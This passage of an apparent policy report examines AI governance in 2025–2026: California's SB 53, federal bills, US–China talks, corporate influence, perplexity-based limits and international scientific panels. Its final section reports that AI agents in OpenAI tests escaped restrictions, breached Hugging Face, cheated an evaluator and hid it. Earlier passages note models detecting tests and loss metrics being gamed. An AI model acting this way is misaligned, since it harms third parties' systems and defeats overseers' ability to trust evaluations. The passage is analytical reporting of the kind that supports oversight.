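| Published safety framework | Required | Recommended disclosure of safety practices | Required of developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Recommended | Included |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Recommended, with legal protection for researchers | Developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators but need not hire one |
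| Means to shut a model down | Required | No recommendation | Absent |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Included | No recommendation | Absent |

The law adopted the working group's main proposals, except that it requires developers only to disclose any outside testing, not to arrange it. The dates suggest that the report prompted the July amendments, but nearly everything in them had appeared in some form in SB 1047. The group identified which parts of that bill people on both sides of the 2024 dispute could accept. Li's participation probably helped, because she had opposed SB 1047 and now put her name to much of its content. The result is close to the incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, since people who expect catastrophe and people who want better evidence first can both support incident reporting.

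SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which may already be out of date. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company trained most of its 2026 models below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. The law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so it might still cover some of these models. But a rule meant for the most capable models could miss several because developers have become more efficient. Legislators foresaw the problem and required the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027.

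### Washington's changes of direction

Biden's order of October 2023 had introduced the same threshold. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model above it and share their safety test results. The administration also created an AI Safety Institute to test models. A president can issue or cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress, and Trump cancelled Biden's on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three weeks later Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California and then New York have since written the threshold into their own laws.

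Congress did little in these years, although in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, imposed much stricter controls on two of Anthropic's models than that order had authorised. By the autumn it had a de facto licensing system.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would work:

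- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

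The idea of requiring approval before release dates back at least to May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to a Senate committee. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth are the closest Congress has come to the demands of the pause letter. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so the models of 2027 would largely fall outside it even if Congress passed it quickly.

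### Does great-power rivalry explain it?

In *Existential Risk*, a 2025 thesis at William & Mary, Kalish asked why the AI safety community had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish found that the community had many of the attributes of an epistemic community. That judgement seems too generous, since the community lacks agreed tests. Kalish blamed the failure on competition between great powers. The American government was receptive under Biden, but later turned to deregulation and wanted to deploy AI for strategic advantage. China supported ethical principles and gave experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

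Rivalry with China could explain much of what happened in 2025, including Vance's speech. But it cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025, because the United States and China were rivals in both years. A state may be free of such concerns because it has no army or foreign policy, but California is home to most of the companies whose lead over China was supposed to be at stake. The cost to those companies did change between the two bills. The shift in Washington is also hard to explain by rivalry, because Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and still issued his safety order a year later. The rivalry was continuing when a different party took power in January 2025.

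The talks of 2026 are a harder test, because they involve the two governments that Kalish studied. In April Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on extinction risk with two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Kalish would have predicted that reaction. Yet in September the same administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

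Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Biden and Xi made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons at a meeting in 2024, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. So Kalish could fairly reply that the talks have not yet produced lasting influence, and nobody has shown that experts brought them about.

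Experts did affect how China discusses AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It finds that when leading Chinese figures signed the 2023 extinction statement and took part in the Bletchley meeting, they made safety a legitimate policy concern, though one that ranked below economic growth. Chinese specialists with international contacts then helped create a national AI safety body that could deal with its foreign counterparts. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 mainland media sources, which found urgent and credible summaries of Western work on AI safety, though they often avoided sensitive subjects such as Communist Party control. Soviet physicists learned about missile defence from Americans in a similar way, but with less publicity.

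Arms control is the best reason to doubt that rivalry alone stops governments from following expert advice. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they agreed to the ABM Treaty, and the experts' argument persuaded them because each side could destroy the other. Rivalry seems to block rules that would slow a country's own companies while leaving its competitor free. It is much less of an obstacle to disclosure rules or agreements that bind both sides. Rivalry is also a convenient argument for anyone who opposes regulation for other reasons, and AI companies have often used it.

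### Companies as experts and regulated parties

Governments need AI companies' knowledge because nobody else has full access to the most capable models. DuPont's scientists were in a similar position in the ozone dispute, but outsiders could measure chlorine themselves. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI companies use their advantage in knowledge. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that both results from industry influence and goes against the public interest.

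They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists from government, universities and civil society, and asked about 15 mechanisms of influence.

| Type | Mechanisms | What the interviewees reported |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | Advocacy came up in 13 interviews; one person suspected companies of stalling standards bodies |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; revolving door | Four named donations and gifts; none reported threats; they disagreed about the importance of the revolving door |
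| Information | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | These came up in 15, nine and one interviews respectively |
| Shared culture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | Seven worried about deference to technical or social status |
| Indirect influence | Academic capture; private regulator capture; public relations; media capture | Academic capture came up in ten interviews |

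Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Interviewees said companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Information management means that companies choose what to reveal. OpenAI, for example, published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Academic capture works through money and computing power. At a conference on AI ethics, one interviewee asked a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

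Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy. They mainly feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed the use of regulation to hurt competitors. This counts against LeCun's suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to shut out open-source rivals, though interviews cannot rule it out in a particular case.

The study has limits, most of which Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and they showed participants a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The harder problem is that the study's definition depends on what counts as the public interest. The interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether a policy has gone against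 it.

Interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments of 2023 would set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said large companies might like to see their existing practices written into law, so that competitors had to match them. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks much like its own. The public gained something, because a company can now face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a promise it once made voluntarily, but companies still decide what to promise. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the law could require it to publish the change and its reasons, but the state had no power to block the change.

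### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026 the companies began to propose measurements on which rules might depend, as well as rules themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text and suggested using that measure to set limits across the industry (Pachocki 2026). Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, which OpenAI published as *People must remain in control of the future*.

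A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average loss over a text the model has not seen, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities once models reached about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

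OpenAI's figures also show how little time such a limit might allow. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, had a loss of about 0.876. Falling from there to 0.69 would take more than eight years at the old rate and about 14 months at the new one.

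Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

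| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum.

Developers could also evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

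Kaplan had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token and 0.6 when it is two. Davidmanheim pointed out that a naive rule would therefore make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. OpenAI staff answered that this was easy to correct, which is true in principle, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

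But Kaplan's main objections do not depend on this difference, and people outside Anthropic had made them first. On the day Pachocki published, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post objected that developers could game perplexity and that a limit on it would not restrict later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called the neglect of later training obvious, though he considered the measure highly useful. Davidmanheim defended the measure in part, arguing that it would be harder to game than most alternatives. Because critics without Kaplan's interests found the same faults, those faults are probably real. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This may be the most serious problem, because a regulator needs to know what becomes dangerous at 0.69, and Pachocki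 himself wrote that he did not know.

Kaplan would also measure a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, an independent comment on the exchange, Lorica (2026) similarly wants more attention to AI's share of the work of building models and to whether monitoring is improving. These measures are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to define. For example, a developer could understate AI's contribution to its research by how it counts the hours.

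Wei and colleagues' interviewees had warned that companies set agendas partly by choosing how safety is measured. This exchange hardly looks like an attempt to mislead, because the two companies disagreed in public and released data that outsiders had wanted for years, somewhat to their own disadvantage. Still, both argued from figures that only they could produce. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Kaplan did suggest having outside auditors work inside the laboratories as a check. The SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators instead, which would be safer in one respect, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

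## International scientific assessments of AI, 2023 to 2026

A government evaluator working inside OpenAI or Anthropic would report to the US government, and other governments would have to trust the American account of the results. Since 2018, politicians, scientists and executives have proposed an international body that could assess AI for everyone, usually modeled on the IPCC. Canada and France announced such a panel in December 2018. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which carried out research projects but never produced an assessment like the IPCC's. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed the idea again in the *Financial Times*.

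### Why one body might not be enough

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper based on an expert workshop, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single body could do everything governments wanted. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but they take a long time to agree and may weaken findings they dislike. A report on only the most advanced models could appear quickly, but many countries might ignore it because they worry more about missing the benefits of AI. Peer-reviewed research is more reliable than a company's own data, but the companies hold most of the latest information.

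The paper therefore recommended two reports. Governments and scientists would spend several years writing one at the United Nations, on AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write the other every year, and it would cover only the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the annual report and found a weakness in each. For example, the OECD had long experience producing technical reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal partner.

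Pouget and colleagues also considered the model of the UN committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists write reports that governments comment on in draft but do not approve. They thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries. They warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. A year later the General Assembly chose a process close to the one they had warned about.

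### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government, with the other participants' support, commissioned a review of the science on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the review, which summarises published research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. It excludes narrower systems, such as facial recognition, and covers benefits only briefly.

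Governments nominate advisers to the report, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, lists them by country. Zeng Yi, who later joined Senator Sanders's panel on extinction risk, advised for China. The advisers comment on drafts and can record a dissent, but the British government gave Bengio the final say over the text. Governments therefore cannot delete sentences, which they can do at the IPCC. But they have not approved the text either, so a minister who dislikes a finding can more easily disown it.

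Ireland's adviser dissented from the interim edition, recording a concern that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". This record is modestly useful because readers can see who objected and to what.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, before one in India. More than 100 experts worked on the second, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

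Writing of the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had far outscored earlier models on hard tests of programming and abstract reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it before the report came out. A year between editions proved too long, so his team began to publish shorter "key updates" in between. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards.

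The International AI Safety Report states disagreement openly instead of using wording that everyone can accept. The 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood of loss of control within several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. An IPCC summary might have left out the worried experts' view.

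The wording still doesn't show how many experts think loss of control is implausible, which is what a minister would most want to know. It would be equally true if 95 in 100 thought so or if only five did. It also gives no probability for "likely". The authors could have asked each contributor for a number and published the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel.

### The United Nations panel

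The UN General Assembly adopted the rules for its own AI panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs, as it did in September 2026. The resolution also created an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report.

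The panel is not allowed to consider military uses of AI, so it cannot assess whether humans must take part in military decisions, a question that Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in November 2026. Its members interpreted the limit broadly and left out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the chosen 40 in February 2026, in a recorded vote that the United States had insisted on. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

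The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer quotes an American official who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and who complained that the selection was not transparent. The objection about authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel no power over anyone and which the Trump administration had let pass six months earlier. The complaint about transparency had more substance, since even Britain, which supported the panel, urged its members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's reported links to state institutions, including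 a large state-owned bank.

The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The panel called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggested more demanding tests, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and continued monitoring after release.

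Because its scope was broad, the panel included evidence that a report on advanced AI alone might have missed. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A health minister in the region may need to know about these errors more urgently than about a model's ability in advanced mathematics. The panel also reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, which leaves most governments dependent on systems they cannot inspect.

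The panel acknowledged gaps in its knowledge, including whether gains on individual tasks would make whole economies more productive and how AI would affect employment. Yet it also drew a firmer conclusion about jobs than its evidence allowed. It compared a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect, and took the difference as evidence that institutions matter. Institutions may well matter, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so the results could differ because the two studies looked at different people.

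The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but its disclaimer contains only a reference to "a broad consensus" and a note that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so readers cannot tell which points members disputed. According to the summary, the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is true whether the chance is 1 per cent or 60. The IPCC's calibrated language has faults, but using it would have forced the members to choose a rough probability.

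### How the panel differs from the IPCC and IPBES

At the UN, the panel most resembles the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The comparison below draws mainly on the resolution, Pouget and colleagues, and an article for the Council on Foreign Relations by Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

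| | IPCC | IPBES | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Six or seven years | About three years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Role of governments | They set the scope and approve the summary line by line | They set the scope and approve the summary in less detail | They appoint the members and hear updates, but do not approve the text |
| Review | Experts and governments comment on successive drafts | Extensive review of drafts, with more input from outside science | Members wrote the first report in about three months, with wider consultation to follow |
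| Conflicts of interest | Member governments decide the policy | Member governments decide the policy | Members must disclose interests before and after appointment |

Governments gave the panel speed and independence largely because they could not agree on closer control. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted some link through which governments could guide the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed it. The governments settled on a vague resolution that left the working methods open. This allowed the members to produce a report in a few months, but left them with no agreed procedure to cite when critics questioned their independence.

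There was wider agreement that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. These members may know things about AI systems that nobody outside the companies can see. They cannot outvote the other 36, but they could influence a text that depends on broad agreement, particularly if colleagues defer to them on technical points. Publishing each member's interests would let readers judge this. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests and the UN to make donations public, but it does not require anyone to publish the members' interests.

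The preliminary report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A link to a company's investor is usually weaker than a job at the company, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding, but the panel should have explained these ties before a journalist reported them.

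Governments also wanted to keep the panel independent of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and responsibility. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run its secretariat alone. The preliminary report nevertheless lists the head of that office as the secretariat's coordinator. Staff from the UN University helped with the drafting and answered to the panel for the report's content, which offers some protection. A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not shown how it understood or secured its independence. Their complaint seems right, because members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but outsiders cannot tell from this how the panel would handle a breach.

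### Who is missing from the definition of AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording hides the people who build AI. He traces the change from the OECD's 2019 definition, which described systems that pursued "human-defined objectives" and were "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union restored the reference to design in its AI Act, but the panel's description mentions neither design nor objectives.

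Salvaggio believes the omission helps companies, because a law that treats AI as an independent actor may not cover whoever trained it. He links the wording to Bengio's concern about extinction and says such warnings advertise the power of the companies' products.

This criticism is partly persuasive, since people design and release every AI system and the panel could have said so in a few words. Dropping "human-defined" from the description of objectives is easier to defend, because trained systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody chose. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. A definition that covered only intended objectives might exclude the behaviour that most needs attention.

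In the rest of the report, the panel also assigns companies more responsibility than Salvaggio acknowledges. It notes that private firms produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training, safeguards and release. It describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio's warning matters most if legislators copy the definition into law without the chapters that follow it.

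### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

The panel wrote in July that the time horizon of leading AI systems, meaning the length of certain software tasks they could complete, was doubling every four to seven months. The data came from METR. A chart in the same report shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. On 20 November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, below the panel's range.

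The difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of 3.6 months compounds. A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table applies this formula to the intervals between different kinds of report.

| Interval | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months (the panel's July 2026 report to the next, due in May 2027) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 6.9 times |
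| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| Three years (IPBES) | 35 times | 512 times | about 1,000 times |
| Five years (AI100) | 380 times | about 33,000 times | about 100,000 times |

If a model succeeds on eight-hour tasks half the time, its successor a year later would do the same on 26-hour tasks under the slowest of these rates and on 80-hour tasks under the fastest. A government that planned for the slowest rate would underestimate the time horizon about threefold if the fastest rate held.

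These calculations assume a constant rate, which is doubtful. METR estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That implies an average doubling time of about 4.2 months, slower than the latest estimate, although the newer figure comes from harder tasks and may not be fully comparable. Progress could continue to speed up, or a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it.

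The longer projections are also unreliable because METR could hardly hire people to do such long tasks for comparison. A thousandfold increase on 27 hours would mean tasks that take a skilled person about 14 working years. METR tests mainly software work, so a tenfold rise in the time horizon does not mean AI has become ten times more useful or dangerous.

Even the yearly figures can mislead a reader who takes them as current. The panel used METR data from 8 May 2026, and its next annual report is due in May 2027, so a government relying on the old report just before then would be using year-old measurements. The International AI Safety Report had a similar problem. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the February 2026 edition cited a doubling time of seven months and suggested that AI might complete tasks lasting several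 hours by 2027. By spring 2026, METR had already measured a model at about three hours, using a stricter reliability standard than usual.

The two reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and both rely on METR for this trend. Their agreement about the speed of progress therefore adds little to METR's evidence.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) follows a much slower schedule, with a report from an expert panel every five years. The first, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The second appeared in September 2021, 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a government that used it as a guide to current AI would have been badly out of date for most of the following five years. The third came out in November 2026.

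The AI100 schedule is better suited to questions that change slowly. Historians, lawyers and economists may need several years of data to judge how AI affects schools or trust in the courts, and an annual report would probably come out before they had it. The study also has no summit deadline. But the long interval between reports makes it a poor source on questions that depend on what the newest models can do.

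Findings within a single report also go out of date at different speeds. The panel's account of who owns the world's computing power will probably remain roughly true for a year or two, and its point that companies design their own tests may last longer, but its benchmark scores will go out of date sooner. The panel wrote that AI still had trouble with complex or multi-step projects, and about two months later AI agents settled the Navier-Stokes problem. Authors could publish the fast-changing measurements every month or two and keep the annual report for matters that need more thought. The key updates and thematic briefs move toward this, but Oweke points out that the UN panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

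### What governments did with the reports

The panel presented its findings to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled the panel for an hour in plenary, straight after the opening ceremony. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

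Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, in consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is close to what Pouget and colleagues had predicted in 2024. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

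The meeting's outcome reflected the governments' priorities more than the panel's main concern. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives its central warning as safeguards failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the meeting's co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four directly addresses the panel's warning, and although the panel had written about all of them, so had many others. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants were more positive, saying that the panel had helped to bring safety and security into a UN debate previously centred on capacity.

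There is somewhat better evidence that the International AI Safety Report has influenced law. Tanner and colleagues record that California's rules on reporting AI incidents, part of SB 53, cover four categories of risk and draw on both the state working group's report and the international one. The international report may have influenced how California classified incidents, but it was not the origin of the duty to report them, because SB 1047 had included such a duty before the first full international edition appeared.

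Participants in the same discussion said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law, and that officials are using them to track risks. If so, this is a notable achievement, because incident records are easier to compare when countries sort them the same way. However, the evidence is second-hand, and Tanner and colleagues do not name the speakers or the law. The report and the law could also have taken similar categories from the same earlier work.

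Neither example shows a government reversing a decision because of an assessment. In March 1988, DuPont reversed its position on CFCs days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Nobody has documented a comparable change by a government or a frontier developer after any of the AI reports. The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed reported safeguard failures and came before the UN panel had published anything.

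The AI assessments are young, and even the IPCC's first report came out two years before governments signed a climate treaty. But the UN panel may have less time than the IPCC had to build influence. Its members' terms run until February 2029, while the General Assembly has so far arranged only one more Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments could then let the dialogue lapse, which would leave the panel without the meeting where it was supposed to present its reports.

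## Expert review of two AI events in 2026

An annual report comes too late to help an official who must respond to an accident within a week. Twice in 2026, experts had to judge an AI development much faster than a yearly schedule allows. In July it emerged that AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Experts were still arguing in October about what the breach had shown. In November Anthropic published a new attack on a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and within three days cryptographers largely agreed on what it meant in practice.

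### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. In its 21 September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that no human directed the individual steps.

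OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion (80,000 Hours, *'Warning shots' for AI*). The known damage was small. Hugging Face said it had found no changes to its public models, though the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. An outside expert nevertheless told Scientific American that people would come to see the incident as an inflection point in AI safety, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

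Most experts were in his position. OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review was meant to be brief and answer specific questions, and METR had said explicitly that it was not a full investigation of the causes. The company that had the accident chose its own reviewers and held most of the records they needed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Whoever picks the extracts from so much material can strongly influence what readers conclude.

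Hugging Face had its own records, which made this incident easier to check than most. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them that anything had happened.

The UN panel produced its brief two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for an international body. It drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel's immediate conclusion was that OpenAI's tests had lacked basic cybersecurity. More fundamentally, it was concerned that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had been present together in a real system.

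The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen. It added that stopping these agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but made no recommendations. It observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason to report incidents internationally.

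The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further than the incident justifies when it announced in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". If OpenAI had neglected basic precautions, the breach is weak evidence about how well good precautions would have worked.

### Misalignment or corporate failure

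In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a company's failure as an unexplained problem inside a model. Two of the three had already questioned the panel's independence in July. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argued that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforce any rules. They wanted the panel to focus on who built and deployed the system, and on holding that company liable.

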